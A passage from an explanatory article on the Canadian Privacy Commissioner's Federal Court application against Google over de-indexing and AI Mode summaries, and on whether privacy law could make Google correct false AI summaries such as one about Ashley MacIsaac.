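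The Commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, reported in August 2025 that Google had broken the law. He recommended that Google de-index the articles for searches of the person's name, but Google refused. The articles would have stayed on the newspapers' websites, and people could still have found them through other searches.

A year later Dufresne went to the Federal Court to enforce the recommendation. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Notice of application filed with Federal Court* (2026), dated 28 August, explains that he had one year from the release of his findings to apply. Bill C-27, which would have given the Commissioner power to make binding orders, lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025.

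Dufresne's application also seeks to have Google "remove, if necessary, all related Google Artificial Intelligence Mode text" containing the disputed results, according to The Canadian Press' *Privacy watchdog takes Google to court* (2026). Without such an order, Google could remove the links to the articles and still repeat their contents in a summary.

Google says any "right to be forgotten" must be balanced against freedom of expression and access to information, and that courts should define it. It welcomed the chance to argue the point. The objection is serious because the articles reported a real arrest, and the public may sometimes have good reason to know about a charge that prosecutors dropped. But according to the court filing, Google has removed more than three million pages from its results in the European Union since 2014, so it already has experience making such decisions.

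No ruling appears to have followed yet.

### Whether the reasoning could reach false AI summaries

A ruling for the Commissioner would probably help people who object to AI summaries of old but accurate stories. The application mentions only AI Mode, but AI Mode is now part of the same product as AI Overviews, so it would be odd for an order to cover one and not the other. The earlier decision that PIPEDA applies to Google's search engine also makes it hard to argue that a summary on the same results page falls outside the law.

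The ruling might be less useful to someone in MacIsaac's position, because the case is not mainly about false information. The investigation did consider whether Google had displayed inaccurate information, according to CADE Project's *Canada's privacy watchdog recommends Google remove sensitive search results*. But Barry Sookman's *Canada right to be forgotten and search engines* (2025) points out that the finding against Google rests only on subsection 5(3) of PIPEDA, which limits companies to purposes that a reasonable person would consider appropriate. Sookman thinks this basis is problematic because the Commissioner did not find that Google had broken any of the statute's specific rules on collecting, using or disclosing personal information.

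Under subsection 5(3), the Commissioner asked whether continuing to show the articles in searches for the person's name served the public interest. A false claim of a conviction would fail that test more clearly than a true report of a dropped charge. Google's free expression argument would also be weaker, because removing a false sentence from its own summary would not hide anyone's journalism.

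However, de-indexing is a poor remedy for an identity mix-up. The articles about the other MacIsaac covered a real criminal case, and the fiddler had no reason to want them removed from every search. If Google had kept them out of searches for "Ashley MacIsaac", its software might not have used them in his biography. But Google's model also generates its own searches, and an order limited to searches for his name might not cover those.

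The accuracy rule fits MacIsaac's case better because it would require Google to correct the statement itself. If the Federal Court decides the present case only under subsection 5(3), it will not have to decide how accurate an AI summary must be, and someone like MacIsaac would need a separate complaint to find out.
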